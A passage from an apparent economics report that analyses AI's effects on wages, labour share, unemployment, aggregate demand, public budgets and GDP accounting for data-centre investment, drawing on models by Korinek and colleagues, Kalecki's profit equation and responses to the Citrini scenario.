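This productivity gain is the same whether AI replaces workers or assists them, but the income is divided differently. When a firm automates a task, all the wages for that task go to the owners of the machines, however small the saving. If software writes a report for $99 that a worker would have been paid $100 to write, the economy gains $1 and labour loses $100. People regain some work through new tasks, except in the extreme scenario, which has no new tasks.

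A hand calculation reproduces the fall in the labour share in the extreme scenario. AI automates 90% of 30%, or 27%, of the work people used to do. That work earned 16.2% of national income, so losing it would cut the labour share from 60% to 43.8%. But automation also makes those tasks much cheaper. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, so buyers spend about a third less on the automated tasks and more on everything else, which brings the share back up to 49.1%. Finally, automation increases demand for capital and raises its price, which lowers the labour share to 45.2%.

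That last effect depends on how readily savers and investors supply more capital. In the model, the user cost of capital is what a unit of capital must earn each year to cover the required return and depreciation. Without AI it is 11.5%, a 6.5% return plus 5% depreciation. The elasticity of capital supply is 3, meaning that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the user cost.

The model then turns displacement into unemployment. Firms lay off cognitive workers, who look for jobs in their old field and outside it. Search outside the old field is much less effective, because a software engineer cannot quickly become an electrician. Cognitive wages also fall slowly, taking a year to close half of the gap to the level at which everyone would find work.

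### What the scenarios give for 2030

| Result for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP at 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
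| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The dollar figures come from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page where readers can enter their own assumptions. Korinek and colleagues also ran the answers of 3,259 American adults through the model, and the median results were close to the substantial scenario.

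In the extreme scenario, labour's total income is about the same as it would be without AI. GDP is 1.32 times as large, at $44.4 trillion, and workers would receive 45.2% of it, or $20.1 trillion. Without AI they would also receive $20.1 trillion, which is 60% of the $33.6 trillion GDP shown in a chart in Brown (2026), *How AI might reshape the economy*. The additional $10.9 trillion of output therefore goes entirely to the owners of capital. Total pay would still be higher than in 2026, because it also grows without AI.

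The multiplication is an identity, but both numbers in it come from the model. Total pay stays constant, but cognitive workers as a group earn 31% less than they would without AI, and other workers gain nearly the same amount in total. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would make up the cognitive workers' loss. That is roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare.

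### When the average wage falls

The finding that labour income hardly changes depends heavily on the elasticity of capital supply. The economists reran the model with other values of this elasticity. The row for total labour income shows their GDP figures multiplied by their figures for the labour share.

| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 | 6 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme: GDP | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
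| Extreme: labour share | 41.2% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 49.1% |
| Extreme: average wage | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Extreme: total labour income | −17% | about 0% | +7% | +17% |
| Substantial: average wage | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |

If capital is plentiful, its price stays the same and workers receive the whole productivity gain as higher wages. If capital is scarce, its owners can charge more, and the average wage falls when the extra they charge exceeds the savings from AI. Wages are most likely to fall when firms automate a lot of work for small savings.

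The model gives an approximate threshold for the elasticity. In the substantial scenario, AI replaces the worker in 0.75 of its uses, each automated task costs labour 0.75 of a task after counting new ones, and the gain per task is 0.45 as a logarithm. The average wage then rises only if the elasticity exceeds:

(0.4 − 0.5 + 0.75 × (0.75 ÷ 0.45 − 0.5)) ÷ 0.6 = 1.3

Here 0.4 and 0.6 are the initial capital and labour shares, and 0.5 is the elasticity between tasks. For the extreme scenario, the formula gives a threshold just under 1. But in the full simulation the average wage is 9.2% lower at an elasticity of 1, so the formula is inaccurate for changes this large. The real threshold lies between 1 and 3.

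Korinek and colleagues chose a value of 3, which they acknowledge implies more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would supply. They argue that most of the new capital is computing equipment, which investors finance in a world market and builders can install in a year or two. This argument may be fair for the modest and substantial scenarios but is hard to accept for the extreme one. Without AI, the model's capital stock would be worth 3.5 times GDP in 2030, or about $117 trillion. The extreme scenario needs 56% more, or $66 trillion, almost all of it added after mid-2026. This would require roughly $18 trillion a year, half of GDP, on top of ordinary investment.

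Even an elasticity of 1 requires almost $40 trillion of extra capital. Foreign savers could pay for some of this, though the equipment would still have to be made. Much cheaper chips would also help. Without either, if AI did 30% of the economy's work by 2030, an elasticity of 1 or less seems more plausible than 3, and the average wage would fall.

### Lower pay or lost jobs

The unemployment figures depend on how quickly cognitive wages adjust. In the extreme scenario, if they adjust immediately, the cognitive wage is 42% lower than without AI and overall unemployment is 3.1%. If they close a tenth of the gap each year, the cognitive wage ends up 2.8% higher than without AI and unemployment reaches 15.2%, even though AI does the same work in both cases. The economists say there is no agreed value for this speed, so forecasting AI's abilities is not enough to settle a dispute about unemployment.

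A rising average wage can also be misleading. The average wage is 1.6% higher than without AI when wages adjust immediately and 11.9% higher when they adjust slowly. But total pay, the average wage multiplied by the number of people employed, is about 2% higher in the first case and 1% lower in the second. With slow adjustment, more cognitive workers lose their jobs and are no longer counted in the average, while those who remain keep most of their pay.

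### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues leave out the possibility that people who lose their jobs will spend less, causing further layoffs. They also do not model how households decide how much to save, or how faster growth would affect interest rates. They treat chips, offices and lorries as one kind of capital, so the model cannot show a shortage of one alongside a glut of another.

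Robotics is also missing, which makes the results look better for workers outside cognitive jobs. Their pay rises 33.6% in the extreme scenario because machines cannot do their work. Adding robots would probably make growth even faster, so their absence cannot explain why growth of 15.4% is so far above the 3.3% that the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect with rapid AI progress.

Anthropic reports that some of the model's reviewers doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. When AI makes a worker faster, the work becomes cheaper and customers buy more of it. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, meeting the extra demand takes only half of the time saved. If the elasticity were above 1, it would take more time than AI had saved, and assisted occupations would grow. The studies the paper cites include estimates above and below 1. Other reviewers thought the extreme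 scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

The initial labour share of 60% is a conventional figure, and other measures are lower. Brown reports a record low of 53% for the second quarter of 2026. That figure and the model's 56.1% for 2030 probably measure different things, so the lower number does not show that the substantial scenario's decline has already happened. Only the change in each measure is informative.

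### Amodei's growth and unemployment

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has repeatedly predicted both very fast growth and mass unemployment. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He described a possible future in which "the economy grows at 10% a year" and "20% of people don't have jobs". About 40% of American adults already have no job, so the 20% presumably refers to the unemployment rate.

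In January 2026 Amodei again spoke of both rates being very high, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth*. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeats an earlier suggestion that sustained growth of 10–20% a year may be possible. By May he was changing his message on jobs, as Lichtenberg reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (2026). But in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he still sees a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job losses, in an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting".

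The table shows what such combinations require after five years. Unemployment starts at 4%, and the labour force grows by 0.33% a year, as in the Anthropic Institute's model. The last column shows how far the labour share would have to fall from 60% for the average wage to stay flat.

| GDP growth per year | Final unemployment | Rise in output per worker | Annual rate | Labour share with a flat average wage |
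|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 6.0% | 45% |
| 10% | 10% | 69% | 11.1% | 36% |
| 10% | 20% | 90% | 13.7% | 32% |
| 20% | 20% | 194% | 24.0% | 20% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 40% between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, while unemployment rises from about 4% to 11.9%. Output per worker therefore rises by 51% in three and a half years, or 12.5% a year. Amodei's combination of 10% growth and 10–20% unemployment would require output per worker to grow by 11.1% to 13.7% a year. This is roughly the extreme scenario from his own company's economists, extended by a year and a half. The combination is consistent with the accounting, but it requires assumptions as demanding as that scenario's, including about the supply of capital.

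Fast growth with high unemployment does not by itself produce the extreme inequality that Amodei fears. If the labour share fell to 45% in the 10% growth and 20% unemployment case, the average employed person's pay would rise by 43% in five years, and workers' total pay by 21%. Total pay would fall only if the labour share dropped below 37%. People without jobs would still be much worse off unless somebody supported them.

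His forecasts for entry-level jobs and total unemployment are also consistent only under certain assumptions. If entry-level positions make up a fifth of white-collar jobs, losing half of them would eliminate about 6% of all jobs. Unemployment would then reach 10% if none of the workers who lost them found other work or stopped looking. Reaching 20% in the same way would require more than half of white-collar jobs to be entry-level. The upper end of his range therefore requires heavy job losses among experienced workers too, or layoffs that spread because people spend less.

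### The evidence on jobs so far

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). But unemployment fell to 4.0% because people left the labour force, which shrank by about 1 million over the year, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The Anthropic Institute's model does not include this kind of adjustment, since all its displaced workers keep looking for work. If the million who left still counted as unemployed, the rate would be about 4.6%, the same as in the substantial scenario for 2030. That scenario's job losses could therefore easily go unnoticed among ordinary fluctuations.

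Studies of occupations exposed to AI have found little effect so far. Federal Reserve economists reviewed the evidence, mostly in June 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They describe the effects on the labour market as small and somewhat mixed, with some signs of an effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. They also think most of the recent rise in productivity growth began too early for generative AI to explain. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a co-author of the model, argued in July that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (2026).

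These findings are evidence against the claim that mass displacement has already happened, but they hardly distinguish between the three scenarios, because all three start from the same AI use in mid-2026 and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. Early effects may also not show up in unemployment if firms reduce pay before they reduce staff.

Hourly wages rose by 3% in the year to November while prices rose by 3.7%, according to Rainey, so real wages fell by about 0.7%. If output per hour is still growing by about 2% a year, the wage identity implies that the labour share is falling by 2.7% a year, or about 1.4 percentage points if it starts at 53%. This estimate is approximate because hourly wages exclude benefits and consumer prices can rise faster than the price of output. It also doesn't show that AI is responsible, since inflation from any source would have a similar effect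 if wages were slow to catch up.

Amodei's five-year period ends in May 2030. With a labour force of about 170 million, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by about 240,000 a month from November 2026 for unemployment to reach even 10% by then, and by about 650,000 a month for it to reach 20%.

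## Who buys the output if wages fall

In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, AI raises output by almost a third, and the owners of capital receive all the extra income. Workers spend most of what they earn and wealthy owners save a good deal, so it isn't obvious who would buy the additional output.

### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) made this worry famous. The investment research firm wrote the essay with the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028, and called it "a scenario, not a prediction". Share prices dipped the week it was published, and according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), this may have been the first dip that a self-published work of fiction helped cause.

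*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* describes a scenario in which companies begin replacing staff with AI in early 2026. Their profit margins widen, and the S&P 500 index of US shares approaches 8,000 by October. Companies put their record profits back into AI computing. Citrini and Shah (2026) call the result "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts "but never circulates through the real economy". By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak, to roughly 5,000.

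Carson Group's *Will AI Lead to a Productivity Boom*, a response from an investment adviser, lists more of the scenario's figures. A recession starts in the second quarter of 2027, the economy enters a deflationary spiral, and GDP in current dollars grows at a mid-to-high single-digit rate. These can't all happen in the same months, because if output and prices both fall, GDP in current dollars falls too. The fast growth must come during the boom before the recession, and in that order the figures are consistent.

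### What the identity rules out

The trading firm Citadel Securities replied within days. Its *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* argues that cheaper production leads to lower prices, higher margins or both. Lower prices let people buy more, and higher margins give firms more to invest. If real GDP rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must also rise. A productivity surge in which demand collapses while measured output rises therefore "violates accounting identities".

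Ghost GDP, as Citrini and Shah define it, cannot exist because all output in GDP has a buyer, except for additions to inventories. A carmaker can store unsold cars for a few months, but an AI company cannot stockpile answers, and computing time that nobody pays for adds nothing to GDP. In the scenario, companies also spend their profits on computing. That money goes to chip makers, builders and power companies, and then to their staff and shareholders, though it may not reach the people who lost their jobs.

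The objection is much weaker against the projection of a slump. The identity linking output to spending doesn't imply that output will rise. Firms may be able to produce more and still cut production because they can't sell what they make. Output and spending would then fall together, so a recession that begins in 2027 is consistent with the identity.

A recession is compatible with rising productivity, up to a point. If unemployment rises from 4% to 10.2% and the labour force stays the same size, employment falls by 6.5%. Output then ends up below its starting level only if output per worker grows by less than 6.9%. The scenario therefore can't include both a deep recession and a very large productivity boom by mid-2028.

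Citadel Securities' argument also has to account for falling prices. Suppose real output grows by 5% while prices fall by 8%. Total spending in dollars then shrinks by 3.4%, and the identity still holds. Falling prices help people who keep their income and owe little. But wages, rents and debts are fixed in dollars, at least for a while, so a fall in dollar spending can bankrupt borrowers even as the economy produces more.

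The consultancy Capital Economics (2026) expects AI to benefit the economy overall, but with losses for some firms and possibly significant financial dislocation. The asset manager Aberdeen Investments added a scenario called "AI eats all the jobs" to its forecasts. Citrini's scenario inspired it, but Aberdeen considers the economic dynamics in its own version more coherent. Both positions depend on who spends the income that workers lose, rather than following from an accounting identity.

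### Where profits come from

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki rearranged the national accounts to answer a closely related question: whose spending do profits depend on? Total income equals total spending. Taking taxes off both sides and adding government transfers, such as pensions and unemployment benefits, gives income after tax. Subtracting what workers receive leaves:

profits after tax = investment + owners' consumption + government deficit + net exports − workers' saving

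Workers' consumption drops out of the equation because firms get back the wages they pay when workers spend them. Wages therefore add as much to firms' revenue as to their costs, leaving total profits unchanged. If workers save part of their pay, firms get back less than they paid out. Profits here are measured before depreciation because investment includes replacing worn-out equipment.

The equation always holds. Kalecki also argued that spending determines profits, since owners can decide how much to spend but not how much to earn. His claim is a behavioural assumption, though a reasonable one in a slump, when firms have spare capacity.

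In the Citrini scenario, as Brady (2026) describes it, AI is "fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand". A single firm can raise its profits by dismissing staff, because few of them were its customers. When all firms do it, the wages they save and the sales they lose cancel out, so total profits rise only if another term in the equation changes.

Other sources of money would sustain spending for a while after wages fall. People who lose their jobs draw on savings or borrow, and the government pays out more in benefits and collects less tax. Profits can therefore rise during the first layoffs, especially if firms are also investing heavily in computing. Both the boom in the Citrini scenario and its end, when savings run out or investment drops, are consistent with the accounts.

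### An example with flat wages

A hypothetical economy, at first without government or foreign trade, produces $300 billion a year. Workers earn $180 billion and spend all of it. Owners receive $120 billion, consuming half and investing half. AI then raises output by a third, to $400 billion, while total wages and the price level stay the same. Profits rise to $220 billion, so owners' consumption and investment together must rise by 83% for all the output to be sold.

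Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, assumes that people spend 85% of labour income and 35% of capital income on consumption. Except in the first two rows, the table applies the 35% rate to owners' extra income. It still assumes that workers save nothing. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| How the economy sells the extra output | Workers consume | Owners consume | Investment |
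|---|---|---|---|
| Owners consume more, investment stays at 20% of output | 180 | 140 | 80 |
| Investment rises, owners' consumption stays the same | 180 | 60 | 160 |
| Investment rises, owners consume 35% of extra profits | 180 | 95 | 125 |
| Government borrows 45 and pays it to workers | 225 | 95 | 80 |
| Government taxes owners 69 and pays it to workers | 249 | 71 | 80 |

Every row adds up to $400 billion, so the extra output can be sold even if wages stay flat. But each row requires a large change in somebody's behaviour. In the first, owners more than double their consumption. In the second, investment reaches 40% of output, about the share in China and twice the share in the United States. In the third, investment reaches 31% of output, and part of that could be data centres.

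Taxing owners requires more money than borrowing, because owners would have spent some of the taxed money themselves. Each dollar the government moves from owners to workers raises consumption by 65 cents, so closing a $45 billion gap takes a $69 billion transfer. That is 17% of output, nearly twice the transfer that Korinek and colleagues calculated would compensate cognitive workers in their extreme scenario. If workers spent only 85% of the transfer, the government would have to move $90 billion, or nine-tenths of the extra profits.

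Rising share prices could also help close the gap in consumption. Wossnig also assumes that owners consume 3% of their wealth each year. If investors valued companies at 15 times their profits, the extra $100 billion of profits would make shares worth $1.5 trillion more, and owners would consume another $45 billion, equal to the gap. This demand depends on the stock market staying high. A 38% crash, as in the Citrini scenario, would reduce owners' consumption by about $38 billion.

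### If nobody spends more

Suppose instead that investment stays at $60 billion, the government does nothing, and owners consume more only if their profits rise. By Kalecki's equation, profits then remain at $120 billion even though firms adopt AI. With AI, wages are 45% of sales and profits are 55%, so output must be $120 billion ÷ 0.55, or $218 billion, 27% less than before AI. Wages fall by 45%, to $98 billion.

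This is the extreme case of the Citrini slump. The accounts balance, but measured output falls and the boom in profits never happens. For this to occur, investment has to stay flat even though AI has made new equipment useful, and the government and central bank have to do nothing. In Aberdeen Investments' scenario of a collapse in AI spending, which it gives a 15% probability, the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates sharply. The scenario amounts to an ordinary recession, in which GDP falls by 1.5% over three quarters and unemployment rises by two percentage points.

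### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why firms would lay off workers even if doing so destroys demand. Its model has several identical firms that sell to some of the people they employ. Each firm chooses what share of its tasks to automate with AI, and each automated task eliminates one job.

In the economists' example, a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so automating it saves $70. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost income through a new job or benefits and is $70 worse off. Workers spend half their income on this industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If there are seven firms, the one that automated the task bears only $5 of that loss, and its rivals bear the other $30.

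Automation also has integration costs, which rise as firms automate harder tasks. In this example, each firm stops after automating 65% of its tasks, when integrating one more would cost $65, the $70 saving minus its own $5 of lost sales. If the seven firms could decide together, they would count the whole $35 of lost sales and stop at 35%. Knowing this doesn't help any of them, because a firm that holds back still loses customers through its rivals' layoffs.

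Owners would earn more if firms automated less. At 35% automation, profits per original task are about $6 higher than without AI, but at 65% they are less than $2 higher. With a very large number of firms, automation reaches 70% and the gain in profits disappears. A monopolist would stop at 35% because it would bear all the lost sales itself. More productive AI worsens the problem because each firm also automates to take customers from the others, but none gains customers when they all do it.

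In the harshest version, integration costs nothing, every firm automates everything, and profits end up lower than if none had. This happens only if firms lose more in sales than they save by automating, which, with the spending habits above, means AI must cost more than $65 for each $100 of wages it replaces. The worst outcome for owners therefore comes from AI that is only somewhat cheaper than people, whereas the phrase "boundless productivity and zero demand" in the paper's introduction suggests AI that is far cheaper.

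Other assumptions also limit what the model can show about a slump:

- It covers one industry in one period.
- Automation doesn't change how much the firms produce.
- The price falls until customers have bought everything, so lost demand reduces profits but never output.
- Owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products.

The last assumption matters most. In the example, the worker loses $70 and the firm saves $70, so income has only changed hands. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that the problem disappears if owners spend enough of their profits in the industry. In this example they would have to spend half, the same share as workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider such a high rate implausible in the cases that matter. That may be right for a single industry, since the owners of a call-centre company probably spend their profits on other things. But that spending becomes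 sales for other industries, and the $30 spent on AI is income for its supplier.

The economists argue that looking at one industry understates the danger, because layoffs reduce spending everywhere. But profits are also spent across the economy, so looking at one industry could either understate or overstate the danger. Their model gives good reason to think that competition can push firms to automate more than is best for them. Whether the whole economy then runs short of demand depends on the terms in Kalecki's equation, most of which the model leaves out.

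In the model, supporting demand and restraining automation are separate problems. A universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, raises sales but not the share of tasks that firms keep for people, because a firm benefits from the extra sales whether it automates or not. A tax on profits doesn't change firms' decisions to automate either. A tax of $30 on each automated task, equal to the loss to rivals, reduces automation to 35%.

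Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also suggest that shrinking profits during mass layoffs would be a sign of the trap, because in ordinary models of competition cheaper technology raises profits. They say that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to test this.

### Following the debts

The example with flat wages covers a single year, but repeating any row of its table every year would change what people own and owe. In the borrowing row, the deficit is 11% of GDP. If it stayed at that percentage while GDP in current dollars grew by 4% a year, public debt would climb towards almost three times annual GDP. In the row with investment at 31% of output, assuming 5% depreciation and 2% growth, the capital stock would rise from 2.9 to 4.5 times annual output, and somebody would have to find a profitable use for it.

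Stock-flow-consistent models track these consequences by recording every payment as someone else's receipt and every financial asset as someone else's debt. Wossnig's model has 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world. It runs for 600 periods, during which machines go from doing half of all tasks to nearly all of them. In every period, deposits and debts across the four sectors must sum to zero, and the sectors' combined net worth must equal the value of the capital stock.

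Wossnig built the model to find out which taxes reach the profits from AI, particularly in a country that buys AI from abroad, such as the United Kingdom. In the model, the AI's foreign owner charges more than the AI costs to run, and the surplus leaves the country as a licence fee worth about 13% of output. The owner then uses this money to buy shares in the country's businesses and ends up with about 69% of the capital stock, which a model of flows alone would not show.

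| Policy | Revenue, % of output | Foreign share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

The 69% comes from assuming that the foreign owner can spend its income only on the country's assets. When Wossnig lets the owner take all the income home as goods, the owner's share of the country's capital falls to zero, but output drops to 70–75% of its previous level because less money is invested in the country. In Kalecki's terms, the same foreign income can come back as investment or as exports, and who owns the economy differs greatly between the two.

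In the model, a government also cannot sustain a universal income paid out of a 15% income tax. It has to borrow to pay interest on its earlier borrowing and ends up with debts of about 420 times output per head, though lenders would refuse to lend before debts got that high.

None of this tests the Citrini scenario, although the accounting is complete. Wossnig assumes that the economy always produces as much as it can and that investment absorbs whatever households and the government don't consume, so the model automatically fills any gap in demand, as in the third row of the table of ways to sell the extra output. Wossnig acknowledges that this excludes a recession caused by weak demand, "arguably the outcome the displacement literature fears most".

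In the model, unemployment changes only how the same wage bill is divided. Unemployment settles at 10% to 20% if new tasks for people largely offset automation, and approaches half of the workforce if no new tasks appear and most displaced workers stay jobless. Wossnig calls these figures the model's least reliable output.

### The government's budget

Transfers need tax revenue, and most governments tax wages more heavily than profits. In the European Union, taxes take 37.0% of labour income and 19.6% of capital income (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026, *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*). At these rates, the government loses 17.4 cents in revenue when a euro of income moves from a worker to an owner.

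The European rates applied to the $300 billion economy raise $90 billion before AI and $110 billion afterwards. Revenue grows by 22% while output grows by 33%, so revenue falls from 30.0% of output to 27.4%. The extra profits yield less than $20 billion in tax, so growth at existing tax rates would not come close to paying for the $69 billion transfer to workers in the last row of that example's table.

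Bastani and colleagues study a milder case, in which machines take over another 5% of tasks in private business and another 2.5% in public services such as schools and hospitals. Output grows by 12%, wages by 2.8% and income from capital by 23%. The labour share falls by about 4.5 percentage points. Because the tax rate on labour income is 17.4 points higher than the rate on capital income, this shift reduces tax revenue by 0.79% of output. Public services also become slightly more expensive relative to other things, and the deficit before interest payments widens by 0.87% of output.

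That result depends on what happens to public services. Bastani and colleagues assume that people want more health care and education as they become richer and that the government provides them, so services grow by 11.3%. If the government instead keeps services as they were, the deficit shrinks by 1.54% of output. Services can grow by 7.3% before the deficit widens. The projections "AI growth will repair public finances" and "public services will keep pace with the economy" are therefore in a conditional conflict at today's European tax rates. Higher taxes on capital or slower growth in other spending would remove the conflict. For example, tying pensions and other benefits to prices or wages would save more than enough in every scenario the economists tried.

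Foreign ownership makes the budget worse. If foreigners supply all the additional capital, the deficit widens even when public services don't grow, because income paid abroad isn't subject to the tax on consumption or, depending on the rules, the tax on capital. The deficit also widens by different amounts in different countries, such as 0.41% of output in Luxembourg, which taxes labour and capital at similar rates, and 1.43% in Slovakia.

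The economists' model has no unemployment, which would cost far more. If unemployment rose from 4% to 10.2%, as in the Citrini scenario, and average pay didn't change, workers would lose wages worth about 3.9% of GDP, assuming a labour share of 60%. If labour were taxed at the European rate and benefits replaced half of previous pay, the government would collect 1.4% of GDP less in tax and pay out 1.9% more in benefits. Its deficit would widen by about 3.4% of GDP without any new policy. By Kalecki's equation, the wider deficit would support profits while it lasted, but in most American states unemployment benefits normally stop after about six months.

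## How data-centre spending enters GDP

Investment in data centres could take up some of the output that workers can't afford to buy. But a dollar that a technology company spends on a data centre usually adds much less than a dollar to American GDP.

Most spending figures in the news are for capital expenditure (capex), the amount that companies report paying for property and equipment. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) cites projections that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will together spend over $800 billion in 2026. The companies' totals include spending outside the United States. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) reports that Microsoft planned to put about $80 billion into AI data centres in its 2025 financial year, and that the company's president said "more than half" would be spent in the United States.

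Capex also covers things unrelated to AI. Amazon spends heavily on warehouses and deliveries, so servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026). But technology companies increasingly lease data centres, and their capex may then exclude what the owner paid to build them.

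The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the GDP figures, counts investment differently. Its measure includes structures, equipment and intellectual property that businesses use for more than a year (Klein 2025, *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP*). Land doesn't count because nobody produced it, so buying a site only changes who owns it. Foreign sites don't count either. Statisticians then subtract imports, since GDP measures what a country produces.

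### One server and one building

Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that an AI data centre costs $4.5 million per server rack, a cabinet with 72 of Nvidia's AI chips. The rack itself accounts for $3 million of that. Suppose a foreign factory makes the whole rack, and American firms put up the building with 10% imported content.

| Item | Company's capex | Investment in the accounts | Imports | US GDP |
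|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server rack | 3.00 | 3.00 | −3.00 | 0 |
| Land | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Building, power, cooling and other | 1.38 | 1.38 | −0.14 | 1.24 |
| Total | 4.50 | 4.38 | −3.14 | 1.24 |

Each dollar of capex therefore adds 28 cents to GDP. The imported server neither raises nor lowers GDP, because subtracting imports only removes foreign production that statisticians have already counted under investment.

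The figure of 28 cents per dollar may be too high, because some of the building's electrical and cooling equipment may be imported. *Much more than microchips* (Horwich, 2026) reports that Mexico is a major source of such equipment. If half of the building's electrical and cooling equipment came from abroad, the whole project would add about $0.9 million to GDP, or 20 cents per dollar spent.

Measurement errors could also make measured GDP too low. If statisticians mistook the server for something its buyer uses up within a year, they would subtract $3 million of imports without adding any investment, and measured GDP would be $3 million too low. Carpinelli and colleagues think some of this may be happening. Klein estimated in August 2025 that GDP would be 0.4% higher if it fully captured the capital spending of the five biggest spenders. The correction would be that large only if the missing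 equipment was made in America or is already counted in imports.

### Renting out the server

Once the data centre is running, its owner can rent out the rack for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year at October 2025 list prices. The effect on GDP depends on the customer. A household's chatbot subscription is consumption, and a foreign company's rental is an export. If an AI company rents the rack to train a model, the training is research, which counts as investment.

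If a carmaker rents the rack to run its production line, the computing is an intermediate input, so the rental adds nothing to GDP by itself. GDP increases only if the carmaker produces more, or if workers it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

Carpinelli and colleagues assume that a large share of AI services goes to final users, because most other firms have barely adopted AI. They therefore expect new data centres to add about as much to GDP through their services as they did through investment. But in *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) write that standard accounts treat most AI production as intermediate. They estimate that Americans spent $219 billion on AI computing in 2025, and assume that about half of that computing went to research and training.

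Household subscriptions account for only a small part of the other half of AI computing. Knightley's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* cites bank records suggesting that 2–3% of American households pay for AI, typically $20 to $30 a month, or about $1 billion a year in total. Exports of computer services are larger, at $82 billion a year in late 2025, but they include every kind of cloud computing. Perhaps half of AI computing therefore reaches GDP directly, mostly as investment in new models, and the expectation that services will soon match capex looks too optimistic.

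Korinek and McKelvey calculate that AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. This is compatible with GDP growth of 2% or 3% because spending on AI computing was only about 0.7% of GDP. Also, where AI is an intermediate input, a quality adjustment raises the seller's real output and the customer's real inputs by the same amount, so the two cancel out in GDP.

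### Furman's simulation

The accounts can't show what would have happened without the boom. The Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated this in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* using FRB/US, a 284-equation model that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting.

American investment in data centres, computers and communications equipment is now about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Furman included in the model only the spending above the 2015–2022 trend. This excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. He assumed that 75% of it was imported, with import shares of about 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and 10% for construction.

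| Simulation | GDP | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Buildout alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Buildout and stock-market rise, third quarter of 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| Buildout alone, end of 2028, if it stays at 1.6% of GDP | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| Buildout alone, end of 2028, if it grows by 0.5% of GDP a year | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

Simple accounting gives almost the same answer for the first row, since a quarter of 1.3% is 0.33%. The model adds two effects that must roughly cancel. People who earn money from the buildout spend more, while the Federal Reserve keeps interest rates higher than it otherwise would, which discourages other spending.

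The result is sensitive to the import share. Van Nieuwerburgh attributes two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus to computing equipment and one-third to property and power. Applying Furman's import rates for computers and construction to that split gives an overall import share of 63%, which leaves American production worth 0.48% of GDP. But Furman says trade data indicate a share above 75%. If the share were 90%, American production would be worth only 0.13% of GDP.

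*Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, reports import shares for equipment only. It puts imports at about 90% of US investment in high-tech equipment. This is a gross share, which is imports divided by investment. A net share subtracts exports from imports first. For equipment of all kinds, the gross share is near 70% and the net share is near 30%, according to the paper's *Accessible Data* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The gross share overstates foreign production if imported servers contain American parts, while the net share understates it if the exports subtracted are unrelated to servers.

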